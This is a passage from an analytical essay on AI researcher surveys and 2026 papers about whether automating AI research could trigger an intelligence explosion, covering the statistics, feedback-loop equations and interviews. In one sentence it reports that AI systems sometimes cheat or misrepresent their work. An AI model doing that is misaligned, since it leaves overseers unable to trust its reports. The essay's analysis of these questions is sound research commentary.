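The most important word in the argument is "if", because the argument is about what would happen once AI did nearly all research and development. It can be correct even if that never happens. Suppose a researcher sees a 30 percent chance of AI ever doing this, because she expects governments to prevent it, and a 60 percent chance of a tenfold speed-up if it does. She should rate the argument at 60 percent, or "about even chance". But her probability that an explosion will happen in this way is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percent. If she overlooked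 the "if", she would choose "quite unlikely", which is two answers lower.

The ratings are therefore not probabilities that an intelligence explosion will occur. A respondent who follows the wording closely should usually give a rating higher than that probability.

### Two ways to misread the result

The top three answers add up to 53 percent, but even leaving the "if" aside, this does not show that most AI researchers think an intelligence explosion at least 50 percent likely. The middle range starts at 41 percent, and only 29 percent of respondents chose an answer that lies wholly above 50. For a majority to have had 50 percent or more in mind, at least seven-eighths of the middle group must have done so. That is possible, but the survey did not collect more precise estimates.

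The margin of error is also about six percentage points, so a survey of all the researchers might have found fewer than half of them in the top three groups. One could say from the same answers that 71 percent of researchers rated the argument's chances as about even or worse.

The other misreading is the survey team's own. In a figure caption in the January 2024 preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues write that most respondents since 2016 have given at least a roughly even chance that technological progress becomes more than ten times faster "within 5 years of HLMI being achieved". The argument does not mention HLMI. Its five years are the time the loop needs to speed up progress that much, and they most naturally start when AI does nearly all research and development.

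Machines could take over research before HLMI, while they still can't do other jobs such as wiring houses. They could also take it over long after, because HLMI only requires that machines be able to do the work. If laboratories kept their human scientists for ten years after HLMI, there might be no speed-up within five years of HLMI even if the argument were correct.

The respondents who rated the argument were not giving a forecast for any date. Their ratings are easy to mistake for a five-year forecast, partly because a figure in the forties for five years would fall between the median forecasts of a dramatic speed-up, which were 20 percent for two years after HLMI and 80 percent for thirty years after.

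### Whether AI will do nearly all the research

Two papers from September 2026 examine the loop in much more detail than a survey question can. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and argues that governments should prepare for an explosion now. Its co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses economic models to work out how strong the loop would have to be to keep accelerating by itself.

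Both papers are mainly about AI doing AI research. The survey's argument is premised on AI doing nearly all research of every kind, which is a much stronger condition.

For AI research, the condition looks closer to being met than it did in 2023. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. In *Automating AI Research*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement.

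These figures come from a company that sells AI and from one of its staff. Writing most of the code is also not the same as doing most of the research. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, and that AI systems sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. But they think the possibility of fully automating AI research within a few years should be taken seriously.

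They also explain why AI research may be automated before most other work. It is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies have excellent data on how their own staff work. Drug development and materials science have fewer of these advantages. AI could therefore do nearly all AI research years before it did nearly all research overall. If automated AI research went very well, though, the resulting systems might be good enough to take over research in other fields quickly. The explosion in AI would then come first and lead to the condition in the survey's argument, that AI does nearly all research.

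The condition is also about what AI does rather than what it could do. Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction. They call research "automatable" once AI can match human researchers at equal cost, but note that slow adoption or regulation could still keep people in those jobs.

Automating "nearly all" of the work still leaves some for people, and that remainder could slow everything else, as waiting times do in a drug project. If people keep a tenth of the original work, the speed-up is at most tenfold, just short of the "more than" tenfold in the argument. Laboratories could, however, move all their otherwise idle human researchers to the remaining tasks, which would help where the work can be divided. Chan and colleagues say there is little evidence on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would limit progress.

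### Whether the loop would keep accelerating

The case for the loop starts with how much research labor AI could supply. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one set of research tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for error. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

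The estimate assumes that AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. If it holds, each improvement in AI would make the AI workforce larger or more capable, so it would produce the next improvement sooner.

A feedback loop need not accelerate. Better computer chips have long helped engineers design better chips without causing an explosion. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because ideas may get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes several possible outcomes, including a loop that only speeds up progress by some multiple and one whose gains quickly fizzle out.

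Chan and colleagues put the contest between more researchers and harder ideas into an equation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the effective amount of research labour. Then software improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much extra researchers add to progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, doubling software quality doubles research labour, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Each improvement makes the next one come sooner if λ is larger than β, but progress slows if λ is smaller.

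Progress therefore accelerates only if the ratio λ/β, which the paper calls *r*, is above 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and for two of the three areas the 90 percent range includes values below 1.

Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress. Each later doubling then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. AI progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months, when a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

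That is well inside the survey's limit of five years, so a much weaker loop would seem to be enough. The same equation gives these results for smaller differences between λ and β:

| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time until AI progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software needed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 76% as long | 17 months | about 370-fold |
| 0.20 | 87% as long | 31 months | 100,000-fold |
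| 0.10 | 93% as long | 5 years | 10-billion-fold |
| 0 | Just as long | Never | None is enough |

A weak loop meets the deadline only if software can improve ten-billion-fold before reaching a limit. Nobody knows how far software can improve, but a 370-fold improvement is far more plausible.

The value of 1.40 for λ is also questionable. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues point out that extra researchers often duplicate each other's work. With λ at 1 and β unchanged, the loop would not accelerate. This shows how much depends on the estimate of λ, but it is only an illustration, since the same data determine both λ and β.

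One likely reason for such a high value is that computing power grew very fast during the same years. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more computing, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge would make *r* too high. They also give reasons why it might be too low. For example, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and one brilliant AI researcher might achieve things that any number of mediocre ones could not.

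With the paper's numbers, the equation makes progress ten times faster after 17 months and infinitely fast after about 19, so it certainly fails at some point. Economists have tested equations of this kind on industries that grow by a few percent a year, so even a tenfold speedup is far outside the range they have tested.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration while people still do much of the research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that doubling research effort doubles that efficiency in the long run. An acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if doubling the efficiency of algorithms produces AI that at least doubles research effort. This works out at about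 15 percent more research productivity for each point on the index.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and engineers at the company reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 percent per point. They would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, so they conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself.

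That conclusion is fragile, partly because it relies on an estimate that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. But if productivity really rose twofold instead of fourfold, the loop would fall short of even this lower threshold. The average over 16 points may also understate recent gains, because later models probably help researchers more per point than earlier ones did. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not yet reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably getting close.

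### Computing power and the five-inputs question

Millions of AI researchers would still have to share computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Based on the limited data that Chan and colleagues review, better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs to be informative.

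Researchers can reply that small experiments often predict what will happen at larger scales, and that AI might become better at making such predictions. But some improvements only pay off with a great deal of computing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

where *A* is the efficiency of algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, even to a million, achieves nothing until someone builds more computers. AI that was brilliant at inventing algorithms would soon be waiting for chips.

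However, computing power can also grow. Companies can spend the revenue from better AI on more chips, which AI can help design. In the survey's argument, AI does nearly all research, including hardware research. Factories and data centres take years to build, so this part of the loop is slower, but some of it could happen within five years.

The same survey asked how AI progress over the past decade would have changed if each of five inputs had been halved: researcher effort, the fall in computing costs, work on larger and more available training datasets, funding, and progress in AI algorithms. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed AI most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it least.

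This seems to be a problem for the intelligence explosion argument. If AI takes over research, researcher effort grows fastest, and the most direct result is better algorithms. Respondents ranked these two factors as the least important. A respondent who thinks that halving the number of researchers would have reduced AI progress by much less than half implies that λ in the equation above is well below 1. With β at about 1, the feedback loop would then die out.

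There is good reason not to rely too heavily on the ranking, though, because the cuts were not equally large, and a larger cut would be expected to slow progress more. For computing, AI Impacts asked respondents to imagine that costs had fallen about half as far on a logarithmic scale. If computing became 20 times cheaper in ten years, as in the 2016 questionnaire, half as far means only about 4.5 times cheaper. By the end of the decade, the same money would buy less than a quarter as much computing, while researcher effort was only cut in half.

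The five inputs also overlap. Funding pays for both researchers and computers, and algorithmic progress comes largely from researchers. Grace and colleagues found that views on every input varied widely. They took the fairly even results as evidence against the common claim that cheap computing is the main cause of AI progress, and they thought researchers and algorithms mattered a good deal even though they ranked last.

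Halving the number of researchers is also a very small change compared with multiplying it by a thousand. To show how much researchers matter, Chan and colleagues imagine today's research staff being ten times smaller or slower, and expect that AI progress would slow dramatically. How much it would slow again depends on λ. Progress would fall to a tenth of its present pace if λ is 1, but to just under half if λ is about 0.32, which corresponds to a 20 percent loss when researcher effort is halved.

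### From faster AI to faster technology

Both papers calculate how fast AI would improve. The argument in the survey requires a further step to conclude that technological progress as a whole would become more than ten times faster.

Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from "broad" abilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could keep improving at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, while remaining an ordinary assistant in a biology laboratory. Progress in AI would then accelerate on some measures without much effect on medicine or energy.

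This is mainly an objection to the condition in the survey's argument, that AI does nearly all research and development, since AI that met it would have to be good at biology too. But the objection matters for anyone who takes AI's current success in programming as a sign that the condition is close to being met.

Even progress in AI could come in short spurts. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. If it reduces the computing for that process to almost nothing, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. AI can create its own training data in fields like programming, where it can check the results quickly, but in biology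 checking may require a slow and expensive experiment.

Training also takes time, and the largest runs can last three months or more. If a year's worth of progress at today's pace took only five weeks, a model trained for three months would be more than two years' worth of progress behind when its training ended. Developers could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one, or find ways to train much faster, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

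They also accept that AI better than humans in every field might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time. To do ten times as much physical research within five years, laboratories and factories would have to double their capacity about every 18 months. The world's supply of AI chips already doubles about every seven months, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Hospitals, chemical plants and power stations would be much harder to expand at such a rate.

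## How the answers changed from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has asked its three questions about the aftermath of HLMI since 2016, and the typical answers have hardly moved. Grace and colleagues list the medians in their preprint on the 2023 survey, with the number of people who answered in brackets:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
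| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| Rating of the intelligence explosion argument | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |

Only the median for superintelligence within thirty years changed, from 50 to 60 percent, and it did so between 2016 and 2022. Over the same years researchers came to expect HLMI itself much sooner:

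| Edition | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 (first published as 2059) | about 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The date for 2022 has two versions because AI Impacts later changed its code slightly and cleaned the data more thoroughly. The one-year difference matters little, but it shows that these dates depend partly on how analysts process the answers. Analysts have to choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The medians for the period after HLMI don't require either choice.

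The 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 is too large for such details to explain. One form of the question produces later dates, but even the respondents who received that form in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away. The 2022 forecast, which combined both forms, was 37 years.

### The 2024 edition

AI Impacts ran the fourth edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. About 10 percent, or 2,052 people, responded. The analysis covers 1,580 of them because AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

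The date for full automation of labor also moved earlier, from 2116 in the 2023 edition to 2098. Press accounts of the 2024 edition do not give its answers on superintelligence, explosive progress or the intelligence explosion argument, so the comparison on these questions stops at 2023. Portfolio covers the forecast dates, the risk of extinction and opinions on the pace of AI development. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives only the figures on extinction.

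Even the newest answers were 21 months old when they were published. Respondents gave them before AI systems wrote most of the code at a company like Anthropic, so the survey cannot show whether that change affected their views.

### A closer HLMI or faster progress

The expected date of HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, so a large change in opinions about its aftermath would have been surprising. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 and the expected date jumped by 13 years, but none of the five medians changed.

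The simplest explanation is that researchers' opinions about what follows HLMI do not depend on when they expect it. The one change in those opinions fits this, since the thirty-year median for superintelligence rose while the expected HLMI date barely changed, and stayed the same when the date changed sharply.

A researcher who now expects HLMI earlier may also have reason to change what she expects afterward, depending on why her forecast moved. If she thinks less work remains than she had believed, that alone doesn't imply faster progress after HLMI. But if she thinks AI is improving faster than she had believed, she should usually expect more to happen in the years after HLMI as well.

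The changes in the forecast dates look more like a general increase in the expected speed of progress. Between 2022 and 2023, the wait for an even chance of HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for full automation of labor fell from 142 years to 93, both drops of about a third. The wait for a 10 percent chance of HLMI fell from seven years to four.

Forecasts for particular tasks fit a general speed-up less well. Grace and colleagues compared 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, and the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11. The average shift was only one year. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so a general speed-up would not have moved their dates very far, but it should not have made about a third of them later.

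To see what a faster car would have done to the answers about the aftermath, take a standard curve for waiting times,

*F*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ)

where *F*(*t*) is the probability that something has happened within *t* years of HLMI. The numbers *s* and *k* can be chosen so that the curve passes through both of the 2022 medians for a question. If everything after HLMI also went faster by a factor of 37/24, or about 1.5, two years would bring as much change as 3.1 years did before, and thirty years as much as 46. Reading the curve at those points gives the answers one would have expected in 2023:

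| | Median in 2022 | Expected after a general speed-up | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within 2 years | 10% | 14% | 10% |
| Superintelligence within 30 years | 60% | 73% | 60% |
| Explosive progress within 2 years | 20% | 26% | 20% |
| Explosive progress within 30 years | 80% | 89% | 80% |

The expected changes at two years are small enough for the surveys to miss, because few people would answer 14 or 26 percent. The expected changes at thirty years are larger, and neither occurred. The calculation is only a rough guide, because it treats medians as if they came from one consistent person, but it suggests that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner without concluding that the years after it would be more eventful.

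One possible reason is that respondents already expected progress to speed up, so they may have had little reason to revise what they thought would come after HLMI. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, 65 percent of respondents thought their area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and only 11 percent thought the opposite. Another possibility is that hardly any respondents worked out the implications of faster progress, which would not be surprising in a questionnaire designed to take about 15 minutes.

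The median could also stay the same even though many individuals changed their answers, if two opposing views are both common. HLMI in 2030 would have far fewer chips to run on than HLMI in 2060, which would make a quick takeoff harder. But researchers who bring their dates forward because current methods are working so well may also expect those methods to keep working beyond the human level.

A more direct test of whether opinions about HLMI's timing and its aftermath are independent would compare respondents within a single survey. If they are independent, respondents who expect HLMI in ten years should give about the same answers about its aftermath as those who expect it in fifty. Stable medians across separate surveys are weaker evidence of independence.

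### What a median can hide

People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can stay the same even when some people change their answers. Suppose 40 of 100 respondents answer less than 20 percent, 20 answer exactly 20 percent, and 40 answer more. The median is 20 percent. If nine of the people with low answers switch to 50 percent, there are 31 answers below 20 percent and 49 above. The median is still 20 percent, but the average has risen by several points.

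Something similar happened with another question, which asks respondents to assume HLMI and divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of people who put it at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. Grace and colleagues report that the median did not change, so comparing only medians would miss this decline in concern.

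A median can also exaggerate a change. When AI Impacts asked directly about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5 percent in 2023 and, according to Portfolio, 10 percent in 2024. But the average rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts pooled the three versions of the question in 2024, 51 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, so the median only just reached that figure. If a few more people had answered 5 instead of 10, the median would have stayed at 5 percent.

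For the intelligence explosion argument, the spread of answers is available for both 2016 and 2023, from Grace and colleagues and AI Impacts:

| Answer | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 23% |

The share of answers at each end of the scale fell by three percentage points, so opinion may have become slightly less extreme. If every answer is counted as the middle of its range, the average was about 43 percent in 2016 and 44 percent in 2023. The average, like the median, therefore shows no general shift towards accepting or rejecting the argument.

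That result may not hold for superintelligence and explosive progress. Respondents gave forecasts on those questions rather than rating an argument, and they had many more round numbers to cluster on. The two-year forecasts in 2016 were also widely spread, so many people could have changed their answers without crossing the median.

### How large a change the samples could reveal

A few hundred people answered each question in each edition, so chance alone will move the results by a few points. AI Impacts reported that 51 percent of the 232 respondents in 2016 and 54 percent of the 386 in 2022 rated the intelligence explosion argument at least "about even", a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. (The 2016 shares in the table add up to 50 percent because of rounding.)

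The standard error of the difference measures how far apart two such samples typically fall by chance. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of people, it is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

With these figures the calculation is

√(0.51 × 0.49/232 + 0.54 × 0.46/386) = √(0.00108 + 0.00064) ≈ 0.041

The gap is 3 points, with a standard error of about 4. If researchers' views had not changed, two samples of this size would still differ by 3 points or more nearly half the time. The true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 11.

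The samples are too small to confirm a 3-point rise, but they are also too small to rule out a moderate one. In 2023, 53 percent of 299 people supported the argument. The true share would have had to change by about 11 points between 2022 and 2023 for a comparison of the two years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual standard of significance. If support among all researchers had risen from 54 to 60 percent, the comparison would probably not have detected it.

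AI Impacts measured the expected HLMI date much more precisely because it put that question to far more respondents, with 1,714 people answering in 2023. Sample size may therefore partly explain why the date changed while the answers about what follows HLMI did not. Still, larger changes in those answers would have been hard to miss. If the typical answer for superintelligence within thirty years had risen from 60 to 73 percent, as in the calculation above, something like 13 percent of respondents would have had to move past 60, a shift of about three standard errors.

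The only median that changed may not reflect a real shift. It would rise from 50 to 60 percent even if the share of people answering below 60 fell only from slightly more than half to slightly less than half. With 214 people in 2016 and 371 in 2022, the standard error for the change in that share is again about 4 points. The table also tracks five medians over two intervals, which makes ten chances for a change, so a single jump is weak evidence that researchers had become more confident about superintelligence.

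### New people, old answers

AI Impacts expanded its survey from two conferences to six venues in 2023, which could have hidden a change of opinion. If researchers at the original two conferences had come to think an intelligence explosion more likely, but those at the added venues were more sceptical, the overall answers might have stayed the same.

The newcomers' views would have had to be very different, however. Researchers from the original conferences made up 58 percent of the 2023 sample. If the share of them who rated the intelligence explosion argument at least "about even" had risen from 54 to 64 percent, only about 38 percent of the newcomers could have given such a rating, since the total was 53 percent. Grace and colleagues found that adding venues had no notable effect on opinion, which makes a gap of 26 points hard to believe. The added venues also cannot explain why the answers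 were so similar in 2016 and 2022, because both surveys used the same venues.

The mix of respondents also can't easily explain why the HLMI date moved. The largest difference between groups that the preprint describes is that people with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than people from other regions. Even replacing all the other respondents with people from that group would shift the date by less than the 13 years it moved between 2022 and 2023.

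The median answers stayed stable from 2016 to 2023 even though the respondents were largely new. In 2023 the median respondent had spent five years in the area of AI where they had worked longest, so at least half had entered that area in about 2018 or later, after the first survey.

This might mean that AI researchers share an outlook that newcomers pick up during their training. It might also mean that the way the question is asked influences the answers. Someone who has never thought about the subject and has to give one probability for two years and another for thirty may well pick a low number and a high one. Even Müller and Bostrom's quite different groups gave the same two-year median of 10 percent for superintelligence.

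There is good evidence that the way a question is asked can greatly change the answers. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. Their answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when the graduates first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed. But if the wording pulls answers towards 10, 20 and 80 percent, repeating it in each survey will make the results look stable even if the underlying opinions change. AI Impacts could test this by giving a random half of respondents a different pair of periods, such as five and fifteen years.

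Surveying the same people over time would separate changes of mind from changes in who responds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) did this in part. It surveyed 296 machine-learning researchers in 2019 and recontacted people who had taken the 2016 survey. The team believed it was the first to return to the same respondents for forecasts of AI progress. The 2019 respondents expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. The HLMI date barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but expectations for particular abilities can shift even when that date stays nearly the same.

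The survey may also be reaching fewer researchers at the leading AI companies. AI Impacts finds people to survey through venues where these companies publish less and less, and according to Portfolio, the survey team thinks company staff are probably underrepresented in the 2024 edition. If these researchers expect faster change after HLMI than academics do, their absence lowers the survey's results and could offset a rise among everyone else. Their small numbers limit this effect. If they had once made up 5 percent of respondents, had all rated the intelligence explosion argument at least "about even", and had then all disappeared from the sample, the share giving that rating would fall from 54 to just under 52 percent.

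## What newer surveys and interviews add

Some newer studies reach more of the researchers at leading AI companies, whom the ESPAI probably underrepresents. Interviews from 2025 include eleven current or former employees of those companies, and an expert panel that started the same year has members from industry. A news site also polled AI researchers in October 2026. But none of these projects asked people to assume that HLMI exists, so their results can't extend the ESPAI series beyond 2023.

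### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews from August and September 2025, each 40 to 60 minutes long. It describes researchers as still divided.

The team invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven had written papers that came up in searches for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Eight had contributed to conference workshops on related subjects, such as AI for programming. The team found the other ten through professional contacts and by asking earlier interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them.

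Seven of the 25 worked at a "frontier" company (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic), and another four used to. Nine were academics, five of them PhD students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

Unlike AI Impacts, Field and colleagues mostly sought people whose work involved self-improving AI. Their interviewees had therefore thought about the question far more than a typical ESPAI respondent, but many may have chosen the subject because they already considered it important.

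The interviewers asked 14 main questions and did not ask for a probability in any of them. Interviewees described how they expected AI to speed up AI research, what they expected companies to do with such AI, and which risks and rules they thought mattered.

Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, which develops better AI still, "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". Past some point the process no longer needs people. Unlike the argument in the ESPAI, this definition has no tenfold speed-up, no five-year limit and no condition that AI does nearly all research. It is also slightly inconsistent, because doublings take equally long in exponential growth but get shorter if each generation arrives faster than the last. An interviewee who expected steady doublings could reasonably have accepted or rejected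 the idea.

The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before asking about an intelligence explosion, the interviewer asked whether people had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within a year. Anyone who didn't know it heard a summary. So the idea of a very fast takeoff had already come up when the interviewees gave their own views.

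### What the interviewees expected

Field also wrote up the interviews for a general audience. The table combines counts from the paper with one from that later article, Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, which is the figure on scaling:

| View | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Automating AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 of 25 |
| AI will gradually go from coding help to autonomous research | 17 of 25 |
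| Scaling up current methods will produce AI that matches human AI researchers | 12 of 21 |
| Some scepticism about explosive growth | 16 of 25 |
| Clear rejection of recursive self-improvement | 2 of 25 |

Of the 25 interviewees, 20 called automated AI research a severe risk and 16 expressed scepticism about explosive growth, so at least 11 did both. The two views are compatible, because a researcher can worry about an explosion while thinking it unlikely. In addition, 17 interviewees feared that AI would improve faster than people and institutions could adapt, which could happen without an explosion.

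Field and colleagues counted 16 of 25 interviewees, or 64 percent, as sceptics because they expressed scepticism at some point in the conversation. An ESPAI respondent who chose "about even chance" would probably have done the same in an hour-long interview, so the 64 percent is not directly comparable with the 47 percent of ESPAI respondents who rated the intelligence explosion argument "unlikely" or "quite unlikely".

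The counts are also rougher than they look. Field alone developed the categories, no one else checked them, and the team used the AI system Claude to sort interviewees' positions on some questions. The paper states in one place that two people clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but in another that all but one acknowledged the possibility of autonomous improvement.

According to Field, the interviewees accepted that AI can improve AI development but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound. Their doubts were partly about resources. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5.

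Fifteen people distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them said the hard part is telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce many ideas. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while a model tends to learn what is typical in its training data. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick the valuable ideas in advance, so a model has little to learn from.

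If this is right, people could still have to choose what to try, and that could hold back the loop. The objection is weaker if experiments are quick and easy to run. A laboratory that can test a thousand ideas overnight has less need to pick out the good ones beforehand, though it needs the computing power to test them all.

### Milestones

In 22 of the interviews, people named milestones or other evidence that would change their minds. Programming came up most often, in eight. A professor in China suggested 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library widely used for building AI models. Several people cited the nonprofit METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a person. A researcher at a frontier company was waiting for AI to manage 40-hour tasks and thought this might take another five doublings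 in task length. The researcher assumed one doubling every four months, which would mean reaching 40 hours in spring 2027.

In five interviews, participants wanted a demonstration, even an unreliable one, such as an AI system training a 7-billion-parameter model almost entirely by itself. One nonprofit researcher would look for AI that made AI researchers ten times as productive. Others suggested that people might no longer understand how a model works, or that companies might start keeping their most advanced systems to themselves.

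Reaching most of these milestones would show that AI can do research, but few interviewees doubted that part of the loop. A professor who expects each improvement to be harder to find than the last would have no reason to change her mind if AI wrote 10,000 perfect lines of code. A researcher at a large technology company suggested testing whether models can judge research ideas in a field they were not trained on, which is closer to what the interviewees disagreed about.

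Some of the milestones may already have been reached. Field cites a setup built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an AI agent changes some code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change and starts again. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how much each round helps with the next.

### Companies and universities

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements to current systems. Academics more often saw large obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough, and were more sceptical about explosive growth. There were exceptions in both groups. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while one company researcher expected self-improvement to be gradual rather than to start suddenly one day.

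The groups are so small that chance could produce a large gap between them. Suppose six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path. If that view had nothing to do with where people worked, six or more of the ten who held it would be in the company group about 12 percent of the time.

The interviewees themselves had several explanations for the divide:

- People who believe strongly in AI are more likely to leave universities for the companies.
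- Company researchers have seen progress from close up, and have watched earlier arguments for why it would stop turn out to be wrong.
- Companies depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.
- Academics remember decades of broken promises about AI, and peer review rewards them for finding fault.

Researchers at companies and in academia also face social pressure. Interviewees at the companies said that people there regularly discuss self-improving AI, with encouragement from leadership. One PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

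Seeing progress up close helps more in judging how soon AI will be able to do AI research than in judging what happens afterwards, because nobody has yet watched fully automated research run for a few years. Company researchers and professors both have to extrapolate about that later period, although company researchers may know more about how much current AI already helps with research.

The interviews can't show how far the ESPAI's shortage of company researchers lowers its medians, because nobody gave a number.

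Several interviewees also reported that researchers in China and Europe were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion than those in Silicon Valley. These few second-hand impressions are weak evidence about researchers in either region. They are also compatible with the early HLMI dates that people with Asian undergraduate degrees gave in the ESPAI, since a researcher can expect HLMI early and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will ever follow.

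### Who would see a takeoff

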